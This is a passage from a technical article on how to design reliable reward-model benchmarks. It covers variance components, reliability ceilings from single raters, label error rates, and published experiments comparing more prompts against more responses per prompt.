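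When the number of responses is fixed at 1,000, the order reverses. The last design in the table has four times as many comparisons as the third, but its reliability of 0.92 is optimistic because the formula treats the ten pairs as independent, although each response appears in four of them. The design would be more reliable than 500 prompts with two responses each only if its ten pairs carried more information than four independent pairs. In a simple model where each response adds its own random error to the reward model's scores, they carry about as much as five or six. That would give a reliability of 0.90 or 0.91, a very small advantage. Experiments on real reward models are a better guide than this simple model.

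The best design also depends on costs. If the total budget is fixed, the most efficient number of pairs per prompt is

n_c = √[(0.120 / 0.030) × (cost of a prompt / cost of a pair)]

where the cost of a pair includes its label. If a new prompt costs as much as a pair, the best design has two pairs per prompt. If it costs four times as much, the best design has four.

The spread between the reward models affects the required test size even more. A reliability of 0.9 requires an error variance of one ninth of σ²m. That takes 540 prompts with one pair each if the standard deviation between the models is five points, about 3,400 if it is two points, and 13,500 if it is one point. A test that is large enough for a varied group of reward models may therefore be much too small for a group of similar ones.

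### Ceilings that more prompts cannot raise

So far, the example has assumed that no rater's tastes favour particular reward models. Now suppose that σ²mr is 0.0005, which means that a single rater's tastes typically move a reward model's accuracy about two points up or down relative to the others. If one rater labels the whole test, the term σ²mr/n_r stays at 0.0005 however many prompts the test contains. As the number of prompts grows without limit, all the other error terms vanish, and the reliability approaches

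σ²m / (σ²m + σ²mr/n_r) = 0.0025 / 0.0030 = 0.83

Hardy and colleagues prove that such ceilings exist for any facet that the evaluator doesn't expand. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) derives the same limit for benchmarks in which a single language model scores other models' answers. This matters for reward models too, because a benchmark that takes all its labels from one language model has only one rater.

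As Anand emphasizes, further gains in reliability also require many more prompts near the ceiling. In the illustrative test, one rater and 450 single-pair prompts give a reliability of 0.75. Reaching 0.80 takes 1,200 prompts, 0.82 takes about 3,100, and 0.83 takes about 12,500. A second rater raises the ceiling to 0.91, and five raters to 0.96.

Adding raters can improve reliability without adding labels. If one rater labels 1,000 single-pair prompts, the reliability is 0.79. If 20 raters label 50 prompts each, it rises to 0.93, because the test averages over 20 people's tastes. Brennan's writing exam shows a smaller gain, with the coefficient rising from 0.74 to 0.76 when each essay prompt has different raters.

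*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) gives an extreme example of a low ceiling on reliability. Its facets were test items and wrappers, the text placed around each item. The interaction between wrappers and models was 13.4 times as large as the interaction between items and models. With one wrapper and one sample of items, the reliability was 0.018. Unlimited items would have raised it only to 0.021. Unlimited wrappers would have raised it to 0.541, but no further, because the interaction between items and models would remain.

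If the object of measurement is a training recipe, random variation between training runs also limits reliability. A test of one trained model per recipe cannot average out that variation, no matter how many comparisons it contains.

### Estimating the components

The traditional way to estimate variance components is to compare mean squares, which are measures of spread at different levels of the data. For a test with one label per pair, the evaluator needs three of them. The first, MS_m, is the variance of the reward models' overall accuracies multiplied by the number of comparisons. The second, MS_mp, measures how much each model's accuracy on a prompt differs from what its overall accuracy and the prompt's difficulty would predict. The third, MS_mc:p, does the same for pairs within a prompt. Their expected values are

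E(MS_m) = σ²e + n_c·σ²mp + n_p·n_c·σ²m

E(MS_mp) = σ²e + n_c·σ²mp

E(MS_mc:p) = σ²e

where σ²e combines the model-by-pair component and the residual. To solve these equations, the evaluator works upwards from the last one. In the illustrative test with 250 prompts and four pairs each, the expected mean squares are 2.74, 0.24 and 0.12. The last gives σ²e = 0.12. Subtracting it from 0.24 and dividing by four gives σ²mp = 0.03, and subtracting 0.24 from 2.74 and dividing by 1,000 gives σ²m = 0.0025.

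In real data, chance can make a mean square smaller than the one subtracted from it, which produces a negative variance estimate. A variance cannot be negative, so researchers usually replace such estimates with zero. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) did this in a G-study of automated essay scoring with 14,400 scores. Hardy and colleagues instead used Bayesian estimation, because simpler methods give unstable estimates when many combinations of conditions have no results, as in the leaderboards they studied.

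If each prompt has only one pair, a G-study can't separate the model-by-prompt and model-by-pair components. It gives only their combined value, 0.150, which is enough to predict the effect of adding prompts but not the effect of adding pairs to each prompt. A G-study meant to compare those two options needs at least two pairs per prompt.

Using only one rater causes a more serious problem, an example of what NCME calls "the problem of one". The G-study then can't separate a reward model's accuracy from its match with that person's tastes. In the example with σ²mr = 0.0005, the estimate of σ²m would be 0.0030 instead of 0.0025. The estimated reliability for 1,000 single-pair prompts would be 0.95, but the reliability for a new test with a new rater is only 0.79.

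Similarly, a single observation of each combination cannot separate interaction from noise. If a reward model disagrees with the only label on a pair, the model may consistently misjudge that pair, or the rater may have made a slip. A generative reward model might also have given a different verdict on another run. The distinction affects how best to spend money on labels. Averaging over three labels per pair would leave the reliability of the 1,000-prompt design at 0.94 if the 0.120 in the illustrative test were all interaction, but would raise it to 0.97 if the 0.120 were all noise in the labels.

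Repeated runs can measure noise only if the model scores the answers anew each time. When Anand asked language models to score the same answers three times, the service handling the requests returned a stored copy of the earlier response in 99.8% of the repeated cases. The noise appeared to be zero until Anand checked the response identifiers.

#### Too few reward models

σ²m is often the least certain estimate, because its precision depends on the number of reward models rather than the number of comparisons. If the true accuracies of ten reward models follow a bell curve, a 95% interval for σ²m runs from about half the estimate to 3.3 times it. For an estimate of 0.0025, the number of prompts needed for a reliability of 0.9 could then be from about 160 to 1,140. With 100 reward models, the range narrows to about 400 to 700. Reward models that share a base model or training data are not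 independent draws, so the real uncertainty may be greater.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) shows how imprecise a G-study with few models can be. The study covered five models, four benchmarks and four scaffolds (the software that surrounds a model during a task). The estimated coefficient was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879, so the ranking could be almost anything from useless to good.

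Anand therefore recommends relying mainly on the smallest difference a test can detect, which is about 1.96 × √(2σ²δ) and doesn't depend on σ²m. In Anand's data, the uncertainty in this difference was only about ±7%, compared with more than 100% for the variance between systems. For the illustrative test with 1,000 single-pair prompts, the smallest detectable difference is 3.4 points. An evaluator could report this with some confidence even after testing only a few reward models.

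#### Right-or-wrong scores

Mean squares work on right-or-wrong scores, but the variance components they produce are hard to compare across tests of different difficulty because differences in accuracy are compressed near 100%. Many researchers therefore use the logit scale, which converts an accuracy a into ln(a / (1 − a)). An increase from 50% to 73% is one unit on this scale, as is an increase from 95% to about 98%.

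Hardy and colleagues model each answer as a random draw whose probability depends on a sum of effects on the logit scale. A single draw has a fixed residual variance of π²/3, or about 3.29, on this scale. Without repeated draws, the highest-order interaction cannot be separated from this residual, as in the mean-square method.

The choice of scale also affects the claim that prompt difficulty cancels. Suppose two reward models are one logit apart, with accuracies of 50% and 73% on prompts of ordinary difficulty. On prompts that are three logits easier, they score 95% and 98%. They are still one logit apart, but the accuracy gap has fallen from 23 points to three. An analysis of raw accuracies would count this change as an interaction between models and prompts. Reliability coefficients from the two scales can therefore differ for the same data, so evaluators need to report which scale they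 used.

### Cronbach's alpha and other older coefficients

Several familiar reliability coefficients are special cases of Eρ². If every reward model judges the same n comparisons, each from its own prompt and with one label, the mean-square estimate simplifies to

Eρ² = 1 − MS_residual / MS_m

This equals Cronbach's alpha, published in 1951, which is usually written as

α = n/(n − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the single comparisons / variance of the total scores)

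When each comparison is scored 0 or 1, alpha equals KR-20, a formula that Kuder and Richardson published in 1937. The variance of one comparison is then a(1 − a), where a is the share of reward models that got it right. An evaluator can calculate alpha from a table of results with one row per reward model and one column per comparison.

Alpha is wrong if the evaluator ignores the fact that some pairs share a prompt. For the illustrative design of 250 prompts with four pairs each, treating the 1,000 pairs as separate items gives an expected alpha of about 0.945, but the correct reliability is 0.912. Averaging the four results on each prompt and using the 250 averages as the items gives the correct figure.

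The Spearman–Brown formula, from 1910, predicts how reliability changes when a test becomes k times as long:

new reliability = k × old reliability / (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

In the illustrative example, a single comparison has a reliability of 0.016. The formula correctly predicts a reliability of 0.94 for 1,000 comparisons from separate prompts, so a test can produce a stable ranking even though each comparison is very unreliable.

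The Spearman–Brown formula overestimates reliability when lengthening the test leaves some of the error unchanged. Brennan shows that doubling the number of essay prompts in the writing exam raises its coefficient from 0.74 to 0.82, not to the predicted 0.85, because the number of raters stays the same. The overestimate can be larger for a reward model test. With one rater and σ²mr = 0.0005, doubling the number of single-pair prompts from 1,000 to 2,000 raises the reliability from 0.79 to 0.81. The formula predicts 0.88, which is above the ceiling of 0.83 for one rater.

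Lee and Harris quote a 2004 paper in which Cronbach no longer considered alpha the most suitable formula for most data. They also reject the common belief that alpha is always a lower limit on reliability. Alpha can overstate reliability when the data omit a source of error, such as a change of raters.

### Reliability among the best models

A reliability coefficient depends on both the test and the group of reward models that took it. Adding a few very poor models to a leaderboard increases σ²m, and therefore the coefficient, without making it easier to tell the best models apart.

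In the illustrative example, a test of 1,000 single-pair prompts has a reliability of 0.94 for a group of models whose accuracies have a standard deviation of five points. Suppose the true accuracies of the leading models have a standard deviation of only half a point. The test's reliability among them is 0.14 if they disagree with one another as often as the rest do, and 0.25 if they disagree half as often. At the higher rate of disagreement, a reliability of 0.9 would take 54,000 prompts.

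Saturation makes the problem worse. When the best reward models get nearly every pair right, few pairs are left that could separate them. Stanford AIMS Lab expresses this as conditional reliability, which is calculated separately for each level of ability θ on the logit scale:

ρ(θ) = 1 − 1 / (I(θ) × σ²), where I(θ) is the sum of P(1 − P) over all comparisons

Here P is the probability that a reward model of that ability gets a comparison right, and σ² is the variance of ability across the reward models. A comparison adds most to I(θ) when P is 50% and almost nothing when P is close to 100%.

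On a test of 200 equally difficult comparisons, given to a group of reward models whose abilities have a standard deviation of one logit, the conditional reliability is 0.95 for a model in the middle of the group, with an accuracy of 88%. It falls to 0.72 for a model at 98.2% and to 0.25 for one at 99.3%. These figures compare each model's measurement error with the spread of abilities in the whole group, and distinguishing the best models from one another is harder.

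A coefficient can be low because the models differ little, rather than because the raters disagree. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026), which used several raters to score language models, reports a coefficient of 0.60 for safety calibration, the only one of its measures below 0.80. Nearly all the models scored close to the maximum on that measure, which left little variation between them to detect. More raters would have reduced the error but could not have increased the differences between the models.

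Harder comparisons can restore the differences between systems. Anand selected test items by how far they separated the systems under test, using a judge that took no part in the later scoring. In a pilot with 15 systems, the variance between systems rose from 0.0027 to 0.6958. The two sets of items also differed in size, so Anand treats the result as evidence of a large improvement rather than a precise estimate.

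## Experiments on adding prompts or adding responses

Generalizability theory implies that a fixed number of comparisons should be spread over as many prompts as possible. When the number of responses is fixed instead, the best design depends on how much information pairs that share a response provide, which has to be found by experiment. Most teams that have tried different designs judged them by validity, meaning how well accuracy on a test predicts the quality of the policies optimized on each reward model. Some also redrew their tests many times and reported how much the result varied, which is evidence on reliability.

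### Ten reward models and their policies

The most direct experiment is an early one, from October 2024. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the same set of about 112,000 preference pairs, but swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a different share of the pairs for each reward model. They then treated each reward model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect proxies for it, which makes 90 combinations.

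The team optimized a policy against each reward model using both best-of-n sampling, with up to 1,280 responses per prompt, and reinforcement learning with PPO. They set PPO's usual penalty for diverging from the starting model to zero.

Policy regret is the true reward that a developer loses by optimizing a proxy. If J(π) is the average true reward of policy π, then

regret = (J_max − J(π)) / (J_max − J_min)

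where J_max and J_min are the highest and lowest values that any policy could reach within a set distance of the starting model. Nobody can find those extremes for a language model, so Wen and colleagues used a substitute that they could calculate, the normalised drop ratio:

NDR = (J(π_proxy) − J(π₀)) / (J(π_true) − J(π₀))

Here π₀ is the starting policy, π_proxy is the policy optimized on the proxy, and π_true is the policy optimized on the true reward with the same settings. Suppose the starting policy has an average true reward of 2, and optimization raises it to 6 with the true reward but only to 5 with the proxy. The ratio is then (5 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 3/4. The ratio rises as regret falls, so a positive correlation between accuracy and the ratio means that regret tends to be lower with more accurate reward models.

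On RewardBench's own pairs, which cover 2,733 distinct prompts, the Spearman correlation between accuracy and the ratio was 0.753 under best-of-n and 0.610 under PPO. Malik and colleagues later also found best-of-n easier to predict than PPO. But reward models of similar accuracy could lead to quite different regret.

Some relationship between accuracy and regret is to be expected. If a proxy is simply the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, its accuracy depends only on s, the share of the gain in the proxy's scores that is real:

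accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√s) / π

At 75% accuracy, half the apparent gain is real, and at 90%, about nine tenths is. Wen and colleagues found outliers that do not fit this model. When they used the reward model trained with no swapped labels as the true reward, optimizing harder on the proxies did almost no damage. When they used the model trained on 15% swapped labels as the true reward, optimizing on nearly all the proxies eventually lowered it, including some with similar accuracy.

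### Two responses per prompt or five

The team then kept RewardBench's prompts but replaced its responses with newly sampled ones. They drew either two or five responses per prompt and repeated the draw 64 times. The table gives the rank correlation between accuracy and the normalised drop ratio, with its spread over the 64 draws.

| Responses in the test | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench's own pairs | 0.753 | 0.610 |
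| Two sampled responses per prompt | 0.635 ± 0.039 | 0.642 ± 0.047 |
| Five sampled responses per prompt | 0.656 ± 0.015 | 0.671 ± 0.018 |

Going from two responses to five raised the average correlation by only 0.02 to 0.03 but cut the spread by a factor of 2.6, so the extra responses improved reliability much more than validity. If the spreads are standard deviations, the variance fell by a factor of 6.8, which means the ten pairs from five responses reduced variance about as much as seven independent pairs would. That is slightly more than the five or six expected from the simple model in the D-study. However, a new test would also have new prompts. The 64 draws don't include the variation this adds, and extra responses can't reduce it, so the total spread would shrink by less than a factor of 2.6.

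Under best-of-n, RewardBench's original pairs, with only two responses per prompt, beat both sampled designs. Their correlation is three standard deviations above the average for two sampled responses, so the choice of responses mattered more than the number. Under PPO, the original pairs did slightly worse than either sampled design.

Replacing accuracy with a more complex measure made little difference. With five responses per prompt, an evaluator can compare the proxy's full ranking of them with the true ranking. The best measure the team tried reached 0.677 under best-of-n and 0.688 under PPO.

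### Which responses and prompts to add

Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from sampling the test responses from the policy that the developer plans to optimize. Under best-of-n, responses from the policy's starting model gave a correlation of 0.644, compared with 0.703 for responses from Vicuna, an older model. Under PPO, the starting model's responses gave the higher correlation, 0.648 compared with 0.527 for Vicuna's.

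The quality of the responses had a clearer effect. The team sorted the responses to each prompt by true reward and built tests from different parts of the range. For best-of-n, accuracy predicted regret best when the chosen response came from the middle of the range and the rejected one from lower down. For PPO, the best tests compared high-ranking responses with middling ones. The team's explanation is that PPO pushes the policy further, so most of its later responses are good and the reward model has to distinguish good from very good. For a similar reason, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) compares whole distributions of reward, because averages miss differences among high-reward responses, which affect optimization most.

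*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* gives a theoretical reason why developers learn so little from some comparisons. In a simplified model of training, a wrong score has almost no effect if the policy is very unlikely to write that response. It is also usually harmless if the score is below the policy's current average, because training steers away from such responses anyway. Adding comparisons between responses like these gives a more precise measure of accuracy, but the errors they reveal would usually have had little effect on training.

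Prompts need to match the intended use as well, at least for best-of-n. Accuracy on RewardBench's code prompts had a correlation of 0.717 with regret on code, but only 0.244 with regret on mathematics. Accuracy on its mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.610 with regret on mathematics. This pattern did not hold under PPO, where accuracy on mathematics had a correlation of only 0.145 with regret on the same prompts. The team suggests that different kinds of prompt influence one another during PPO training.

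### Three budgets

Five responses per prompt require more resources than two, so Wen and colleagues also compared designs with equal budgets. The results depend on how the budget is measured.

In experiments with a fixed total number of responses, using more responses per prompt generally predicted regret better than using more prompts. The advantage shrank as the total grew. Similarly, in the D-study example, 200 prompts with five responses each did slightly better than 500 prompts with two.

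The team then fixed the number of pairwise judgements an annotator makes. They simulated an annotator who sorts the responses to each prompt by comparing two at a time and sometimes makes mistakes. The annotator preferred the better response 88% of the time when its true reward was one point higher, and 73% of the time when it was half a point higher. With the number of judgements fixed, extra responses still helped for best-of-n, but the benefit shrank quickly as more were added. Extra responses had no clear benefit for PPO.

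Most of this follows from the number of judgements that sorting requires. Putting five responses in order can take seven judgements, so 700 judgements cover either 700 prompts with two responses each or about 100 prompts with five each. The 100 sorted lists yield 1,000 labelled pairs, but if ten overlapping pairs are only about as informative as seven independent ones, they provide no more information than 700 separate pairs, and the test covers only a seventh as many prompts. Sorting also spreads mistakes, because one wrong judgement can misplace a response relative to several others.

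Finally, the team increased the total beyond about 5,500 responses and found that the correlation levelled off. RewardBench has only 2,733 distinct prompts, and two responses per prompt had already used them all, so every larger test added responses to the same prompts. The plateau therefore doesn't show that new prompts wouldn't have helped. It also doesn't show that a ranking becomes reliable at that size, because even a test with no sampling error would predict regret imperfectly.

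In its 2025 conference slides for *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, the team stated more simply that adding responses per prompt beats adding prompts on a fixed budget. That is good advice if the budget counts each response, as when an automatic checker or a language model grades them one by one. It is doubtful for someone paying people to compare pairs, except perhaps for the first one or two extra responses. Neither budget counted the work of getting new prompts, so a benchmark maker who has to collect original prompts from users has another reason to get several responses to each prompt.

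### How far these results reach

The 90 combinations provide much less evidence than 90 independent cases would. Two reward models agree on the same share of pairs whichever of them is treated as the true one, so there are only 45 different accuracies. Each reward model was also used to train only one policy per method, so all the PPO results come from ten training runs. A correlation of 0.75 would have a 95% interval of about 0.64 to 0.83 with 90 independent points, and 0.23 to 0.94 with ten. The uncertainty here is somewhere in between. The ± figures in the table don't include it, because they reflect only the redrawing of responses. Comparisons between test designs are more reliable, since each design was tested on the same ten models, but the results might differ with other reward models.

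A second set of PPO results in the paper suggests how large the uncertainty is. The team repeated the analysis on the same reward models with various penalties for drifting. The main experiment used no penalty and gave a rank correlation of 0.610 between accuracy and the normalised drop ratio, but the repeat with no penalty gave 0.484. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which is more than four times the gain from using five responses instead of two. With a moderate penalty of 0.05, the correlation was 0.669.

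The true reward was also artificial, a kind of set-up that Gao and colleagues devised in 2022. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers usually make the "gold" reward model much larger than the proxies, to imitate human preferences that are too complex for a proxy to capture. In Wen's main experiment, however, the true reward and the proxies had the same size and starting point and differed only in randomly swapped labels. Real reward models also make systematic errors, such as favouring long answers.

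Outside this set-up, the team trained reward models of different sizes, from half a billion to 72 billion parameters, on the same data, and models of one size on different amounts of data. Accuracy predicted best-of-n regret much less well when the amount of data varied than when model size did. They also scored public reward models on RewardBench and used each for best-of-32 sampling on MT-Bench. More accurate models tended to give better results, but results again differed widely between models of similar accuracy. The benefit of extra responses remained when they changed the policy to a Qwen model.

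### A hundred prompts with 256 responses each

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used far more responses per prompt in *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models*. They picked 100 varied prompts from a public helpfulness dataset, sampled 256 responses to each from a Llama 2 chat model, and had GPT-4 score every response from 1 to 10, averaging ten scores for each. Scoring all 25,600 responses cost $199.30, or about 0.8 cents per response. Evaluating a new reward model on this set requires no further labelling, because all the responses already have scores.

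By "reliability", Chen and colleagues mean that a reward model's highest scores go to good responses, which measurement theorists would call validity. Their measure, RETA, takes the responses that the reward model ranks in its top fraction η:

RETA(η) = average over prompts of (mean GPT-4 score of the top fraction η / mean GPT-4 score of all responses)

A reward model that chose at random would score 1. With η at one quarter, perfect selection would score 1.184, and the best of the ten reward models tested, Starling-7B, scored 1.063. Dividing by each prompt's average keeps prompts with generally high or low scores from distorting the result.

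The formal definition of RETA assumes an unlimited supply of responses, but the team had to estimate it from 256. With small samples, the cut-off for the top quarter is inaccurate. Using all 256 avoids that problem but gives a single estimate that depends heavily on chance. As a compromise, the team drew 200 samples at each of several sizes, from about 121 to 201 responses, and averaged the results. This makes better use of the existing responses but adds no new responses or prompts.

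Chen and colleagues developed RETA because they found best-of-n scores unstable. They ranked the reward models by the quality of the response each one placed first, then by that of the response it placed second. One reward model rose from seventh place to second, and another fell from second to sixth. Starling-7B came first both times, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.67. Some disagreement is expected, because each ranking uses only one response per prompt, or 100 responses for each reward model. A reward model may also give its first and second choices nearly the same score. The top quarter contains 6,400 responses, so chance affects its average far less.

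However, RETA is more stable partly because it measures the quality of the reward model's top quarter of responses, rather than only its first choice. A developer who uses best-of-64 sampling gets the first choice, which may be poor even when the top quarter is good. Three of the ten reward models selected worse responses as η approached zero. To get a more stable estimate of first-choice quality, that developer would need to test more prompts.

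The small number of prompts also limits RETA. With the variance components from the worked D-study, a test of 100 prompts could not exceed a reliability of 0.89 on accuracy, however many responses it had. Chen and colleagues built a second benchmark from 20 two-turn conversations. Ziya-7B ranked second on it, after ranking eighth of ten on the first. The task changed along with the prompts, so sampling error may not fully explain the difference.

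#### High accuracy and poor selection

RAFT-3B, a public reward model trained for the helpfulness dataset, was right on 83.3% of the dataset's own test pairs, while the next best model was right on 75.0%. Yet RAFT-3B came second to last on RETA, with a score of 1.036, which is about 20% of the improvement perfect selection would bring. Starling-7B achieved 34%, despite a test accuracy of only 70.6%. Chen and colleagues suspect that RAFT-3B had seen the test pairs in training.

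Chen and colleagues' results support the claim that accuracy on the dataset's own pairs is a poor guide, but not their broader conclusion that accuracy in general is. Across the ten reward models, accuracy on those pairs has a rank correlation of only 0.12 with RETA at one quarter. Accuracy on all possible pairs among the 256 new responses has a correlation of 0.90. Some of this agreement arises because both scores use the same responses and the same GPT-4 grades. But when the team measured accuracy on different prompts, with just two new responses for each, its correlation with RETA was still 0.85.

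A conventional test with many prompts and one pair each gave nearly the same ranking as RETA, provided the responses were new. The conventional test cost 1.68 times as much to label, which is a fair argument for RETA's design. Ten reward models are too few to say which ranking was better. Chen and colleagues left the link between RETA and reinforcement learning for later work.

### One right answer against several wrong ones

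Programs can often check answers in mathematics, so labeling many responses per prompt takes little effort. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* introduced RewardMATH, a benchmark that compares one right solution with nine wrong ones. The paper reports that RewardMATH scores closely track the results of optimized policies, while RewardBench scores track them only weakly. The format is also much harder. *AceMath* (2024), a report on training models for mathematics, gives accuracy above 95% on RewardBench's mathematics pairs but about 30% or less for most reward models on RewardMATH, where guessing would score 10%.

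In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (2025), Kim, Kang and colleagues compared 16 test designs built on the same 500 mathematics problems. They measured the degree of overoptimization in best-of-n sampling for 14 reward models. For each model, they plotted the true quality of the selected response as n grew, once with selection by the reward model and once with ideal selection, then divided the area between the two curves by the area under the ideal one. Calculating this for one reward model took more than 500,000 scored responses, so a small test that predicts it would be useful.

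The table shows the share of variation in overoptimization (r²) that some of these tests accounted for, with two different policies.

| Responses for each problem | Counts as correct | Mistral policy | Llama policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench's own pair | Right above wrong | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One right, one wrong from a random model | Right above wrong | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| One right, three wrong | Right above all wrong | 0.92 | 0.74 |
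| One right, nine wrong | Right above all wrong | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| One right, nine wrong | Each pair separately | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Three right, three wrong | All right above all wrong | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Three right, three wrong | Each pair separately | 0.89 | 0.71 |

The largest improvement came from replacing responses without adding any. RewardBench pairs a human solution with one from an early version of GPT-4, and the human solutions are much shorter, so a reward model can often tell them apart by style. Replacing both with more comparable responses raised r² from 0.03 to 0.82 for the Mistral policy. Like Wen's results, this shows that the choice of responses in a test can matter more than their number.

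Adding more wrong answers per prompt helped further, mostly up to three. But much of the gain from using nine came from the stricter scoring rule. When Kim and colleagues scored each of the nine pairs separately, r² was 0.85, barely above the 0.82 for a single pair. Requiring the right answer to beat all nine raised it to 0.94. The strict rule penalizes even one bad mistake among the nine, which is enough to make best-of-n sampling pick a wrong answer. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) similarly cites evidence that worst-case scores predict later performance better than averages do.

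The extra responses must also differ from one another. Three wrong answers from different models gave an r² of 0.92, whereas three versions of one wrong answer in different styles gave 0.21. RM-Bench builds its nine comparisons per prompt from such style variants. They test whether style skews a reward model's scores, but they cover far fewer kinds of mistake than nine unrelated comparisons would.

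These results are uncertain because they come from only 14 reward models. With that sample, an r² of 0.82 has a 95% interval from about 0.52 to 0.94, though comparisons between designs are more precise because all the designs used the same models. The designs with more responses per problem also had more responses in total, so unlike Wen, Kim and colleagues did not test whether adding responses helps more than adding problems when the total is fixed. Overoptimization was also measured using best-of-n sampling, and the design that best predicted PPO results was not the one that predicted overoptimization at close to 0.9. The former had an r² of more than 0.83 with PPO results, and the latter had 0.74. Kim and colleagues therefore advise against choosing a test just because it predicts overoptimization well.

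They repeated the comparison for code and safety with three right and three wrong responses per prompt. This design predicted best-of-16 results better than RewardBench or RM-Bench in both areas. But for safety, the r² was not statistically significant, and RM-Bench's scores had a strong negative correlation with the results.

### Ties and differences between prompts

Extra responses provide little information if the reward model gives them all the same score. Ties are common with generative reward models that grade on a scale. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 66.5% of pairs from the same prompt were tied. At that rate, five responses to a prompt would give only three or four untied pairs out of ten.

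The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels across all the responses, but choosing the top-scoring response for each prompt achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would bring. Most of the variation in scores was between prompts. The judge and the labels agreed on which prompts had good answers overall, which doesn't help to choose among the answers to one prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was 0.27. An evaluator who collected one response per prompt could measure only the overall correlation, so any test based on scores needs at least two responses per prompt.

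Asking GPT-5 to compare two responses directly worked much better. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21% to 61%. The set included 500 very easy pairs, which raised both improvement shares. Even so, changing the question helped more here than a few extra responses per prompt could have.

Some uses of a reward model depend on differences between prompts. For example, a developer may score responses to thousands of prompts and keep the best 30% of the whole collection as training data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, trained reward models with and without information about the average rating of each prompt's responses. At the larger of two model sizes, the version without this information was slightly more accurate within prompts (76.1% against 75.3%), but the responses it selected from the whole collection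 had an average rating 0.12 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.16). Within-prompt accuracy does not measure this difference, however many prompts or responses are added, because adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt changes none of its comparisons.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training extremely slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses that a policy is likely to write. The same reward model may separate another policy's responses well, so the best reward model depends on the policy. An evaluator can estimate this separation without enlarging the test if the test has two responses per prompt sampled from the policy. Half the average squared difference between their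 scores estimates the variance of the reward, which can be compared across reward models once their scores are on a common scale.

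## How wrong and disputed labels raise the number needed

Better prompts and responses improve a test only if its labels are right. The sample sizes given earlier for telling two reward models apart assumed that every label was right, but annotators make mistakes, automatic checkers have bugs, and people disagree about which response is better on many pairs. Random errors raise the number of comparisons needed by an amount that is easy to calculate. Errors that resemble a reward model's own mistakes are worse, because adding comparisons doesn't remove their effect.

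### Random label errors

Suppose each label is wrong with probability ε, regardless of the pair and of what the reward models chose. A reward model with true accuracy a gets a hit when it and the label are both right or both wrong, so its measured accuracy is

a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε = ε + a(1 − 2ε)

With ε at 15%, a reward model that is right 80% of the time scores 71%, and one that is right 78% of the time scores 69.6%. A perfect reward model would score only 85%. The two-point gap has shrunk to 1.4 points, which is 1 − 2ε times its true size. The discordance rate has not changed, because the label plays no part in whether two reward models choose different responses. The gap therefore shrinks while its standard error stays almost the same, and the number of comparisons needed rises by a factor of

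1 / (1 − 2ε)²

When 15% of labels are wrong, an evaluation needs 2.04 times as many comparisons. Detecting a two-point gap at a discordance rate of 20% then takes about 8,000 comparisons instead of 3,900. An evaluator who knows the error rate can convert the measured gap back into the true one, but this increases the gap and its standard error by the same proportion, so the test still needs 8,000 comparisons.

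The factor grows quickly as the error rate rises. Lambert and colleagues estimate that annotator disagreement capped accuracy at 60 to 70% on older test sets. Under this model, that would imply error rates of 30 to 40%, and an evaluation would need 6 to 25 times as many comparisons.

Even a low rate of label errors matters when evaluating the best reward models. If 5% of labels are wrong, a reward model with a true accuracy of 97% scores 92.3%, and about 63% of its apparent mistakes are label errors.

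### More pairs or more raters

Benchmark makers often ask three or five people to label each pair and keep the majority's choice. If three raters make independent errors at rate ε, their majority is wrong with probability 3ε² − 2ε³. When ε is 15%, the majority is wrong 6.1% of the time, which cuts the number of pairs needed from 2.04 to 1.30 times what an error-free test needs. But each pair now takes three labels, so the number of labels rises from 2.04 to 3.9 times that of an error-free test with one label per pair. The table gives the requirements at other error rates as multiples of the error-free test.

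| Error rate of one rater | One label per pair: pairs and labels | Three labels per pair: pairs | Three labels per pair: labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.23 | 1.03 | 3.1 |
| 10% | 1.56 | 1.12 | 3.4 |
| 15% | 2.04 | 1.30 | 3.9 |
| 20% | 2.78 | 1.59 | 4.8 |
| 30% | 6.25 | 3.10 | 9.3 |
| 40% | 25.0 | 11.4 | 34 |

Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice* that, if the labelling budget is large enough, collecting one label per item is the best way to identify the better of two binary classifiers. A reward model choosing between two responses is such a classifier. For example, if each label is wrong with probability ε, a majority vote of three raters multiplies the measured gap between two models by 1 + 2ε(1 − ε), which is at most 1.5. Spreading the same labels over three times as many pairs multiplies the ratio of the gap to its standard error by √3, or about 1.73. For small budgets,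 they calculated the exact probability of identifying the better classifier for nearly five billion combinations of accuracy, label error and gap, and single labels were consistently best.

Majority voting needs fewer labels if a third person is asked only when the first two disagree. At an error rate of 15%, this takes 2.26 labels per pair on average and gives the same majority label as always asking three people. The test still needs 2.9 times as many labels in total as an error-free one. Single labels also did better in experiments. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) measured how often repeated studies gave the same ranking. Rating n documents once consistently gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice.

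#### When several raters are worth paying for

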